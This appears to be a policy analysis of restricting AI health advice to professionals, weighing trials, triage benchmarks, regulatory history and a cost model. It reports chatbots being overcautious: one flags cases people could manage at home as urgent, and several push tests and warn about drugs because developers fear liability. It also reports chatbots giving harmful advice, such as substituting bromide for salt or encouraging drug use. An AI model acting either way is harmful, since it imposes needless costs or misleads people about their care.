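Most of the loss happened in the conversation. People tended to give the facts a few at a time, and they sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also led to very different advice. Two participants described the same bleed in the brain. One wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly told them to get help immediately. The other called it a terrible headache, and the chatbot suggested it was a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room.

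The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were among the best models in late 2024. Greater medical knowledge would hardly have helped, since the models could already identify the right answer 95 per cent of the time, but a newer model might be better at getting the facts from people. The participants were also not ill and worked from written scenarios. If the chatbot asked whether a rash was raised, they could answer only if the scenario mentioned it, whereas a real patient could look again.

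A chatbot that asks the questions itself seems to recover part of the lost accuracy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users who described real symptoms of their own to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a diagnosis, some with the standard questions that doctors learn and some with questions the model came up with. Measured against diagnoses that participants had received from a clinician, these four were on average 28 per cent more accurate than the first. Their lists of up to five possible conditions included the right one about three quarters of the time.

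The study does not overturn the Oxford result, because five guesses are easier than one and nobody in it used a search engine instead. But it suggests that laypeople did badly in the Oxford study partly because the chatbots left them to decide what was worth mentioning. If the same is true in mental health, Nevada's ban on purpose-built AI has the perverse effect of leaving people with general chatbots that mostly let the user lead the conversation.

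Users may not notice whether the help they get from AI is good. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with one that took people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8 per cent of the step-by-step group felt prepared, compared with 57.0 per cent of the plain chatbot group. Clinicians also rated the step-by-step conversations more highly on average. Across individual conversations, however, patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings. AI advice looks like a credence good in this respect, since the people who were pleased with a conversation were not reliably the ones who had received good help.

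### Wrong answers in 2026

Several tests give medical cases directly to newer AI systems, without a member of the public relaying them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January. It used 60 cases written by clinicians, each varied in 16 ways, and checked how urgently the tool told the patient to seek care. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) ran a similar test for mental health in April. A third test, NOHARM, uses 100 clinical cases and a standard set by 29 physicians. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports NOHARM's latest results.

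| System | Date of test or report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | February 2026 | Not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies (Ramaswamy and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | Missed none of 28 psychiatric emergencies, but chose the right urgency in only 43% of all 112 responses (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*) |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2026 | Potential for severe harm in 8.9% of cases (Klaus and MacCarthy) |
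| Llama 4 Maverick | December 2026 | Potential for severe harm in 24.5% of cases (Klaus and MacCarthy) |

ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes. It did worse with less obvious ones, and told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within a day or two. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that the tool was also too cautious in 64.8 per cent of the cases that people could have managed at home. GPT-5.4's errors in the psychiatric test were mostly overcautious too.

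Advice that understates urgency endangers the patient, while advice that overstates it leads to needless visits. A needless visit for the rash would cost the insured person $50 in fees and time, and the uninsured person $170. A developer who fears lawsuits will prefer to overstate urgency, because nobody sues over being told to see a doctor.

The NOHARM figures are alarming, and Klaus and MacCarthy treat them as a threat to public health. But the figures measure how often chatbots give answers that could cause severe harm if someone acted on them, not how often users are harmed. To judge a restriction, we would also need to know how often what people would use instead is as bad, and a rate for chatbots alone doesn't show that.

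People have been hurt by acting on AI advice alone. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He had studied nutrition at college, which may have given him the confidence to experiment. He ate sodium bromide for three months and arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal, and he spent three weeks in hospital. In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots. None repeated the mistake, but they left out important information.

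### AI or a doctor

In studies that compare the two directly, AI often does better than doctors, usually under conditions that handicap the doctors. Breda and colleagues gave clinicians the transcripts of 517 of their chatbot conversations and asked for up to five possible diagnoses. Other clinicians then compared these lists with the AI's, without knowing who had written which. The odds ratio was 2.56 in the AI's favour. In a paired comparison like this, that means that when only one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis, it was the AI's list

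2.56 / (1 + 2.56) ≈ 72 per cent

of the time. This is a real advantage in reasoning from the same facts, but the clinicians could not ask a question of their own, take a temperature or press on an abdomen.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot in which an AI system called AMIE and primary care physicians each held video consultations with actors playing patients. AMIE scored 97.5 per cent for reasoning and diagnosis, and the physicians scored 76.2 per cent. For what they noticed by watching and examining the patient, the scores were 70.4 and 55.0 per cent. Software did the marking, and may have favoured answers phrased the way software phrases them. Medical Economics describes an even less fair comparison, in which a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks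 or the internet.

Evidence from real patients is thinner. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) covers a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons they had set in advance, but they had to correct or add something in up to six. The study had only 98 patients and no comparison group, so it could easily have missed a danger that affects one person in a hundred.

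A 2023 trial that Medical Economics also describes randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to adjust their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI or to have their physicians adjust it. The AI group reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while the physician group took more than 56. The physicians presumably knew how to adjust insulin, so the AI was probably faster because it could help every day, whereas a patient may wait weeks for an appointment.

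Utah's prescription pilot also tests AI on a narrow task. TechTarget reports that Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a physician. Physicians also reviewed the recommended renewals and mostly agreed with them. Their agreement is encouraging about renewals, but it only compares the AI's judgment with doctors' judgment on the same requests, so it is weak evidence of whether patients stay healthier.

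None of these studies tests AI the way Chan and Chen tested NPs in emergency departments, by following similar patients with new complaints after different practitioners had treated them. AI's lead is clearest in written cases and in tasks where someone has already made the diagnosis. We don't yet know whether it would hold in a clinic where many patients have new, unexplained symptoms.

### AI as well as a doctor

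Many people who ask AI about their health also see a doctor, so the effect of direct access on the visit matters too. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this, run at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, the team gave a link to a free chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain physicians, usually about a day before the appointment. They compared 11,666 visits. Forty-four per cent of the patients were farmers, and consultations lasted about nine minutes.

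The chatbot encouraged tests and discouraged drugs. It recommended tests without reservation in 94.5 per cent of the replies that mentioned them, and added a warning in 87.6 per cent of the replies that mentioned antibiotics. Chen and colleagues put the patients' opening questions to six other models, including GPT-5.5, and all showed the same tendency. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to developers' fear of liability. A drug that harms someone can lead to a lawsuit, while the patient or insurer pays for an unnecessary test.

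Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a base of 87 per cent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23. Only 17.1 per cent of them actually opened the chatbot. If the link changed nothing for the rest, the effect on each user was

4.6 / 17.1 ≈ 27 percentage points

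for prescriptions, by the same reasoning that Chan and Chen applied to the staff roster. The corresponding rise in testing was 16 points.

Chinese hospitals are known for prescribing too much, and prescriptions fell most among physicians who had prescribed traditional medicines most heavily before the experiment. This supports the idea that informed patients get less unnecessary treatment, but some of the prescriptions physicians no longer wrote may have been useful. Total spending did not detectably change. Patients were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean they had recovered or had lost faith in the hospital. In surveys, patients with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, but few patients answered, so this evidence is weaker.

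If AI were available only through physicians, patients would lose this check on them. The check had an effect in the experiment, and that effect is probably good on balance in a system that overtreats people. But the same cautious chatbot could do harm where patients get too few medicines.

### A doctor with AI

The strongest trial of AI used by professionals took place at 16 primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most patients there. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI tool and 51 to work without it. The tool, which ran on GPT-4o, read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The trial enrolled 9,691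 patients between April and July 2025.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. Failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics (one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other), so a clinic with unusually sick patients could distort these raw figures. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

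Reviewers who read 2,000 sets of the officers' notes did judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the officer had AI. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), had a similar result. According to Devex, the tool cut diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent. Fewer errors should eventually make patients healthier, but two weeks may be too short to see the effect. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool might help more in a worse clinic.

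Clinicians in Kenya often failed to catch an AI's mistakes, which weakens one argument for having a professional as intermediary. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024 and found actively harmful AI advice in 115 of them. The harmful advice ended up in the final record in 67 cases, so the clinicians stopped only about four in ten. Clinicians also rejected good advice. A panel in the Penda trial reviewed 1,000 of the AI tool's red alerts and judged about 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of cases and partly in 57.3 per cent, and the panel judged their decision justified in only 28.4 per cent.

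Even so, AI seems to have removed more danger than it added. In the 2024 records, it fully corrected a risk in the clinician's own notes 118 times, while 67 of its harmful suggestions got through. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, patients gained overall, though less than they would have if clinicians had been better at telling good suggestions from bad.

Physicians with more training have the same difficulty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin complaints each answered 16 questions with an AI's help. The researchers deliberately included some questions that the AI got wrong, without telling the physicians. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the AI when they should not have. Someone with a rash is better protected using AI through a physician than alone, but by less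 than the physician's credentials suggest.

The tool in Nairobi cost four cents a patient. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it, so the tool improved the officers' work but did not let them see more people or help those who could not get an appointment before.

### Therapy

In the main randomised trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot, published in 2025, Heinz and colleagues gave some of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access to Therabot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further among the Therabot users. A waiting list is a fair comparison for someone who cannot find a therapist, but it makes the chatbot look too good as a replacement for therapists. Staff monitored Therabot's messages, so the trial does not show how well it would work without monitoring. The Illinois ban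 covers products of this kind.

The worst reported harms involve companion bots, which companies design to keep people talking, often as an invented character. Families have sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenage users. The lawsuits are a sign that something may have gone terribly wrong, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, and a court has to decide how far the chatbot was responsible. Companion bots have little in common with Therabot beyond the technology, so it is a mistake to use evidence about one to judge the other.

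General chatbots, which are what most people use, lie somewhere between the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message unpredictably when a patient mentioned suicide. The message appeared more often when the patient described no particular method than when they described one, although a specific plan is usually more worrying.

### Law

Legal help has no trials comparable to the Kenyan or Chinese ones. In 2024 Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim reported a field study in which they gave legal aid workers paid AI tools, and about nine in ten said they had become more productive. If that is right, organisations that turn away half of their eligible applicants could help more of them. But the workers were rating themselves, and finishing letters faster does not necessarily mean that more tenants keep their homes.

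Researchers studying people without a lawyer have mostly counted lawsuits, as Shah and Levy did, but those counts don't show whether people get better results. If AI encourages people with weak cases to sue, the success rate of self-represented people will fall even if AI helps each of them argue better. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give AI to a random subset of people who already have a case, such as tenants with an eviction notice, and compare how many in each group keep their homes.

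### Who gains most from AI?

AI tends to help weaker professionals more than stronger ones. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, doctors made treatment decisions for stroke patients with and without AI. With AI, the share of correct decisions rose from 60.0 to 84.6 per cent among non-specialists and from 66.7 to 83.3 per cent among junior specialists, while the most expert specialists did not detectably improve. Patients who see a less expert doctor therefore have the most to gain when the doctor uses AI.

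Among people using AI for themselves, the pattern may be the reverse, with those who are already stronger gaining more. The clearest evidence comes from education. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a random subset of 318 university students access to GPT. Students who already knew more, or attended higher-ranked universities, tended to question the AI more actively and to benefit more. In Google DeepMind's 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, eight weeks with an AI tutor in teacher-led lessons raised maths scores on average, and the stronger pupils gained most.

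A junior doctor knows which facts about a stroke patient to enter into a chatbot and can tell when its answer makes no sense, while a patient may not be able to do either. Skilled users therefore get more from the same chatbot, so an average V_AI overstates its value to people who struggle to describe their symptoms. Chatbots that ask the questions might narrow this difference, but Breda and colleagues did not show whether less educated people gained most from them.

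Medical trials provide little direct evidence about education, health literacy or language. Among patients offered a link to the chatbot in Sichuan, those who were younger, male or employed were more likely to open it. Doctors did not treat their other patients differently, so people who ignored the link got no indirect benefit. Tan and colleagues enrolled only English speakers with an Android phone. Ramaswamy and colleagues detected no difference in ChatGPT Health's advice by the patient's race, sex or difficulty in getting care, though their data could not rule out a difference that matters. Even if identical descriptions get equal answers, that would not help someone who cannot write the description.

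### The missing trial

None of these studies has results for people like the uninsured person who stays at home with the rash. The patients in Sichuan had appointments, and those in Nairobi were already at the clinic. Breda and colleagues could check their chatbot's accuracy only for people a clinician had diagnosed. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of tools that tell patients how urgently they need care, found only four eligible studies. All four were in high-income countries, and none tested a language model.

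For the poorest users, the most important comparison is between AI and whatever they do when they cannot afford a professional. A trial could recruit people who have put off care because of its cost, give half a current chatbot in their own language, and leave the other half with their usual sources. After six months, researchers would count missed emergencies, needless bills and untreated illness in both groups. The Oxford trial came closest to this design, but its participants were not ill and did not face medical bills.

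## How far do findings about clinicians apply to AI?

Full practice authority and licensure waivers changed which professional a patient could reach, but patients still had to go through a professional. Dillender and colleagues similarly note that abolishing a licence lets new people into an occupation, while full practice authority only adds to the tasks existing licence holders may do. They found that job advertisements for nurse practitioners asked for much the same skills after the reforms as before.

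Direct use of AI is a bigger step, because no licensed professional is involved when the person with the rash acts on a chatbot's opinion. AI also differs from clinicians in its cost, its errors and how fast it changes. Some of these differences strengthen the conclusion and others weaken it.

### An NP without a supervisor is still an NP

When a state ends physician oversight, nurse practitioners keep their training, their licence and usually their malpractice insurance, and they can still lose the licence if they harm a patient. The lack of clear harm after these reforms is therefore evidence about removing only one of several protections. For someone using a chatbot, a professional may be the only protection, so the nurse practitioner studies probably understate how much harm a professional could prevent.

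AI in medicine is partly regulated. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. They ask whether AI should hold a licence, as clinicians do. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, "digital boards" would hear complaints under the proposal and could demand changes to a model or suspend its licence. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for riskier functions, and the developer for low-risk ones that the AI performed more independently.

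An interview published by Penn LDI describes how an AI might qualify to work in a rural clinic. It would have to match the median score of recent human candidates on the medical licensing exams, then treat patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The supervised period would probably reveal more than the exams, because the models in the Oxford trial did far better alone than when people used them.

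A licence of this kind would make the evidence on nurse practitioners more relevant to AI. Without one, AI users have more to gain from a professional's check than nurse practitioners' patients had, though the Kenyan review showed that such checks often fail.

### One more user costs almost nothing

Nurse practitioners (NPs) take years to train, so freeing them from oversight added care slowly. Dillender and colleagues found that NPs worked 5 per cent more hours after such a reform. In a hypothetical district where ten NPs each provide 3,000 visits a year, that increase would add 1,500 visits. In KFF's March poll, 32 per cent of adults nationally used AI for health. At that rate, 6,400 of the district's 20,000 adults would use it each year. If a restriction on AI sent a quarter of them to an NP once, it would create demand for 1,600 visits, more than the reform would add.

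The NP studies therefore probably understate how much access a restriction on AI could take away. The telehealth studies may too, because a waiver adds little access when clinicians have no room for new patients, whereas a chatbot can always take more users. But low cost can spread harmful advice as widely as helpful advice. If the advice does more harm than good on average, a restriction does more good the more conversations it stops.

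Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that licences will hold prices up while the cost of producing professional judgement collapses, and that licence holders will keep the difference. The paper is an opinion piece without data. Its prediction is plausible where the law still requires a professional's signature, but it depends on how hard professionals compete to sign.

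### The same mistake a million times

Clinicians make different mistakes, while one fault in a popular model can affect everyone who asks a similar question. Suppose a million people ask about a medicine, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting dangerous advice. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 people get it, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32.

If instead there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model gives everyone the same dangerous answer, the expected number of people who get dangerous advice is still 1,000. But usually nobody gets it, and very occasionally a million people do. Real chatbots fall between these extremes, because their answers vary with the wording of the question.

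A trial with a few thousand patients could easily miss a fault like this, so a good average result is less reassuring for a chatbot than for a large group of NPs. But a developer who finds the fault can correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with a bad habit shared by thousands of clinicians. A professional intermediary will catch the fault only by checking the answer against something other than the same model. Even a different model may not help much, since all six other models tested in the Sichuan study shared the chatbot's preference for tests over drugs.

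### A ban can leave the less tested product

People who lost a therapy app under Illinois' ban on AI therapy could turn to a free general chatbot at any hour, because the state does not penalise people for asking, as Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* points out. Patients have no similar substitute when the law bars a nurse practitioner from working alone.

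The loss of access is therefore smaller than the telehealth studies would suggest, but the remaining product may be worse if the ban removed one that had been better tested. Therabot had at least been through a randomised trial. Other products sold for therapy have done badly in tests. Popular Science describes one that encouraged a user posing as a recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

### Laws change more slowly than models

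Congress passed a law allowing over-the-counter hearing aids in 2017, but the FDA didn't publish the necessary rule until August 2022. ChatGPT has been available to the public for less time than that. A 2024 study of a chatbot may already describe a model that hardly anyone uses, while a 2016 study of NPs is still useful for understanding NPs today.

A restriction based on a weak model's mistakes can outlast those mistakes, especially since states seldom repeal licensing laws. An update may also make a well-tested model worse while its approval remains valid. The licence Penn LDI describes would expire after one or two years and require continuous monitoring. The monitoring matters more than the expiry date, because a developer may replace a model several times in two years.

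### What happened when people chose their own medicines?

Medicine sales offer a closer comparison with AI because they include cases where people did manage without a professional. *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (Peltzman, 1987) examined whether requiring a prescription makes people healthier. Many countries had such rules but did not enforce them, so in practice people could buy strong drugs as easily as aspirin. *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?*, Peltzman's shorter account for general readers, describes a comparison of nine middle-income places that enforced the rules between 1970 and 1980 with 13 that did not.

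Deaths from infectious diseases other than viral ones were a quarter as common where governments enforced the rules, but those places were also richer. After Peltzman adjusted for income and other factors, no statistically significant difference remained. Deaths from poisoning were about equally common with and without enforcement, although richer places usually have fewer. Peltzman therefore concluded that enforcement had raised poisoning deaths by 50 to 100 per cent.

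That second result depends heavily on the adjustment. If both groups had 10 poisoning deaths per million people, an increase of 50 to 100 per cent would mean that the expected figure for the enforcing places was only 5 to 6.7. With 22 places in the comparison, that figure could easily be wrong. Peltzman calls the evidence crude and tentative. Death statistics also miss most of the harms and benefits of medicines.

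The proposed explanation is more useful here than the estimate. The explanation is that people who treat themselves are aware of how little they know, so they tend to choose mild remedies. A rule that sends them to a doctor removes this reason for caution, and they get stronger remedies. Enforcement seemed to raise the use of prescription-type drugs by more than half.

A chatbot could remove the same caution in people without examining them as a doctor would. This may have happened to the man who poisoned himself with bromide. Peltzman's findings are a good reason to check whether a restriction reduces harm, but they are weak evidence that people will be equally careful when a fluent chatbot tells them what to take.

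### Closing the counter

Mexico began requiring prescriptions for antibiotics in 1984, but pharmacies still sold about 40 per cent of them without one. According to *Regulation of antibiotic sales in Mexico*, the health ministry explained in 2005 that it had not enforced the rule because many people still lacked health coverage, and it worried about what they would do if they couldn't buy antibiotics without a prescription. Mexico and Brazil began to enforce prescription rules in 2010.

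*Impact of Over-the-Counter Restrictions on Antibiotic Consumption in Brazil and Mexico* (Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2013) compared quarterly antibiotic sales from 2007 to 2012 with sales of blood pressure medicines, which the restrictions did not affect. Antibiotic use fell at once by 1.35 standard daily doses per 1,000 people in Brazil and by 1.17 in Mexico. *Prohibition of OTC sales of antibiotics not sufficient to promote appropriate use* (Mexico's National Institute of Public Health, 2013) puts the falls at about 24 and 12 per cent. The longer trends, upward in Brazil and downward in Mexico, did not change. Sales figures don't show how much of the fall was needless use and how much was sick people going without antibiotics they needed.

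Mexican pharmacies responded by bringing in doctors. *The role of health regulations in the rational use of medicines* (Arriola-Peñalosa, 2015), written from within the country's health regulator, reports that the number of pharmacies with a consulting room rose from 4,370 in 2010 to 10,000 in 2012. They were soon providing 250,000 consultations a day, compared with 290,000 at the country's main social security institute. Some chains had opened consulting rooms before 2010, so the rule cannot explain all of them. But Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues note that consultants had recommended the rooms to pharmacies as a way to avoid losing antibiotic sales.

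These rooms mainly serve people with low and middle incomes, according to *The Real Practice Prescribing Antibiotics in Outpatients*, so the rule may have left poorer patients with a doctor nearby. But the doctor works beside a shop that profits from the prescription. If a law required a professional to approve AI advice, a similar trade could grow quickly, with clinicians approving answers in bulk for a small fee. People could still get the advice, but the approval might offer little protection.

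Australia made all codeine prescription-only in February 2018. *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* (Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found fewer pharmacy sales, emergency visits and calls to poison centres afterwards. In the paper's own data from 464 general practices in Victoria, the number of patients prescribed codeine jumped by 76 per 10,000 and then fell back over two years. Doctors did not prescribe more of other opioids instead. This is stronger evidence for a restriction than Peltzman's comparison is against one, because the studies followed one drug before and after a clear change.

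Patients who were prescribed codeine only after the change were somewhat more likely to live in better-off areas than those prescribed it before. Of the newer patients, 36 per cent lived in the least disadvantaged areas and 9 per cent in the most disadvantaged, compared with 33 and 11 per cent of the earlier patients. People with more money may have found it easier to get codeine from a doctor when they could no longer buy it over the counter. But the study does not show who had bought it that way, so we can't tell whether richer or poorer people lost more.

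### Opening it

The first over-the-counter contraceptive pill in the United States reached shops in 2024. Rodriguez, Burns and colleagues (2025) surveyed 320 people who bought it and 666 who got a pill by prescription (*Over-the-Counter Oral Contraceptive Use and Initiation of Contraception*). Of the over-the-counter buyers, 31.6 per cent were uninsured, compared with 3.5 per cent of the prescription users. The over-the-counter buyers were also more likely to be teenagers or to live in rural areas.

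Excluding people who had relied on condoms or emergency contraception, the adjusted chance of having previously used no contraception was 42.4 per cent among over-the-counter buyers and 10.6 per cent among prescription users. The study recruited through pharmacies, a website and online advertisements, so the exact percentages may not hold for all buyers. Some previous non-users would also have got a prescription eventually. Still, uninsured people were among the most likely to use direct access in this study, and the nurse practitioner and telehealth studies provide almost no evidence about them.

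Naloxone, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, shows that people may not get a product even when they can legally buy it. *Early estimates of awareness and uptake of over-the-counter naloxone* (Jacobson and Powell, 2025) reports a June 2024 survey of 1,515 adults, in which more than 60 per cent did not know they could buy it off the shelf. Of all respondents, 3.6 per cent had bought it that way, compared with 19.7 per cent of the 71 who thought themselves very likely to overdose. For *Naloxone Availability and Cost After Transition to an Over-the-Counter Product* (Marley, Annis and colleagues, 2024), researchers posed as customers at 192 North Carolina pharmacies. After over-the-counter sales began, the share of pharmacies that could supply naloxone that day without a prescription rose from 42 to 58 per cent, and the average price fell from $91 to $63. *Availability of Naloxone in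 Retail Pharmacies Following Introduction of Over-the-Counter Status*, a wider survey of 1,108 pharmacies, found it more often in communities with more white residents. A free chatbot has fewer problems with price and stock, so closing access to it could take away more than a ban on over-the-counter naloxone would.

The best trials of people doing a professional's task themselves are of hearing aids. *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors* (Itatani and Zavaglia, 2026) reviews the largest, in which 584 adults received the same devices. After six months, those who fitted their own did about as well as those fitted by an audiologist. In another trial, with 245 adults, those who had an audiologist scored about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale, though those without one still scored close to four.

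Prices fell too. In *Within Earshot*, a report for an advocacy group, Garden-Monheit, Ramamurti and Freer say that a pair of prescription hearing aids used to average $4,744, and that over-the-counter aids now cost a few hundred dollars or less. But uptake has been slower than expected, and Itatani and Zavaglia report that most buyers still seek professional support. It is also unclear whether the cheaper devices reached the people who needed them most. *Hearing Aid Use Trends Among Older Adults by Income* reports that, before these devices went on sale, hearing aid use was rising among older Americans overall but falling among those with low incomes who lived outside metropolitan areas.

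People who fit their own hearing aids can hear whether speech has become clearer and try again if it hasn't, but a person with a rash can't tell by looking whether "contact dermatitis" is the right diagnosis. The hearing aid trials therefore apply best to AI tasks where users can check the result themselves, such as understanding a letter from a landlord, and least to assessing new symptoms that might be dangerous.

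### Which findings carry over?

| Finding | Does it carry over to AI? | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| People with several chronic conditions made more visits when NPs became independent | Partly | AI gives them useful help, beyond simply more answers |
| Little evidence shows that physician oversight improved NPs' care | Hardly | AI has training, testing and accountability comparable to an NP's |
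| Many patients stopped seeing their clinician when telehealth waivers expired | Partly | Users do not simply switch to another chatbot |
| Telehealth waivers did little for new patients | Probably not | AI runs out of room for new users, as therapists do |
| Prescription rules did not detectably reduce deaths from infection (Peltzman) | Weakly | People stay cautious when a chatbot sounds sure |
| Enforcing prescription rules cut antibiotic use (Santa-Ana-Tellez and colleagues) | Partly | Authorities can close general chatbots as well as specialised ones |
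| Pharmacies added doctors when they needed prescriptions to sell antibiotics (Arriola-Peñalosa) | Probably | Approving AI advice is quick and profitable |
| Uninsured people made up a large share of over-the-counter pill buyers (Rodriguez and colleagues) | Probably | They know about AI, can use it and have few other sources |
| People fitted their own hearing aids almost as well as audiologists did (Itatani and Zavaglia) | For some tasks | Users can tell whether the help worked and recognise danger signs |

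## Who would bear the costs and benefits if AI were available only through professionals?

The example of the two people with the rash used invented numbers. Replacing some of them with data from surveys, price lists and the telehealth studies gives a rough estimate of how a restriction would affect 1,000 American adults who ask AI about their health. The estimate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what an average AI answer is worth or how much harm it does, so those figures are still assumptions.

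### A thousand people with a question

Suppose each of 1,000 people who use AI for health asks one question a year that might justify seeing a clinician. In a May 2026 KFF poll, 16 per cent of adults had no health care provider they trusted to answer their questions. Of these, 36 per cent were uninsured, compared with 7 per cent of adults who had such a provider. Out of 1,000 adults, that makes 781 insured people with a trusted provider, 102 insured people without one and 116 uninsured people. According to Texas 2036, 31 per cent of insured adults and 40 per cent of uninsured adults use AI for health. At those rates, the 1,000 AI users would include 756 insured people with a trusted provider, 99 insured people without one and 145 uninsured people.

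These sizes are approximate. Lacking a trusted provider is not quite the same as lacking a regular one, because some people may distrust doctors rather than lack access to them. The estimate for the uninsured group may also be somewhat too high. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) reports that 11.6 per cent of adults under 65 were uninsured in a federal survey, and nearly all older Americans have Medicare.

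Many people use both AI and a clinician, although the opening model treated them as alternatives. KFF found that 58 per cent of those who asked AI about physical health later saw a clinician, and I assume they would have gone anyway. A restriction can therefore send only the other 42 per cent to a clinician, and some of them will give up seeking help instead.

The expiry of the telehealth waivers offers a guide to how many people would drop out of care. For primary care, Bressman and colleagues found that expiry multiplied the odds of a patient and clinician meeting again by 0.79. They did not report how many would normally have met again. If it was 50 in 100, expiry reduced that to 44, so about 12 per cent of the patients who would have continued dropped out. For patients more than 200 miles from their clinician, the same calculation gives 21 per cent. I use 12 per cent for insured people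 with a regular clinician and 21 per cent for insured people without one, who also lack easy access to care.

Both are probably too low for AI users. The telehealth patients had all seen their clinician at least twice, and some continued by video after it became unlawful. According to Penn LDI's *A Big Boost for Patients That Largely Went Away*, Bressman's team had suspected that some patients and clinicians would decide continuing "wasn't worth the trouble". An AI user with a passing question has even less reason to go to any trouble.

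### What a visit costs each group

As before, a clinician's help is worth $80 and the visit takes $30 worth of time, but the charges now come from real prices. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) reports an average copayment of $27 for primary care, so a visit costs an insured person $57, including time.

People without a regular clinician also have to wait. In 15 large metropolitan areas, new patients wait an average of 23.5 days for a physical with a family doctor, according to AAFP's *Appointment wait times in family medicine up 16% since 2009*. If the visit loses 50 cents of its value each day because the rash fades or gets worse, the wait costs about $12.

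An uninsured patient pays the cash price. *The relationship between community social risk factors and regional hospital-reported ... prices* (Chang and Psek, 2024) found a median of $176 for a 30-minute new-patient visit, using prices that hospitals reported in May 2022. Including the value of the patient's time, the visit costs $206, but it is worth only $80 to the patient. Half of the areas had prices between $115 and $269, and even at $115 the patient would stay at home. Going to the emergency department at eleven at night would cost even more, with a median cash price of $553 for a mid-level visit.

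Let s be the share of a group that the restriction sends to a clinician. The average change for each user is then

s(V_pro − c_g) − V_AI.

Let the benefit of an AI answer again be $60, so that V_AI is 60 − H, where H is the expected harm. The restriction starts to help a group when H exceeds

H* = 60 − s(V_pro − c_g).

| Step | Insured, regular clinician | Insured, no regular clinician | Uninsured |
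|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 756 | 99 | 145 |
| Relied on AI alone (42%) | 318 | 42 | 61 |
| Give up when AI closes | 38 | 9 | 61 |
| See a clinician instead | 280 | 33 | 0 |
| Net value of that visit | $23 | $11 | None |
| Average gain from visits, over the whole group | $8.52 | $3.67 | $0 |
| Harm at which the restriction starts to help (H*) | $51 | $56 | $60 |

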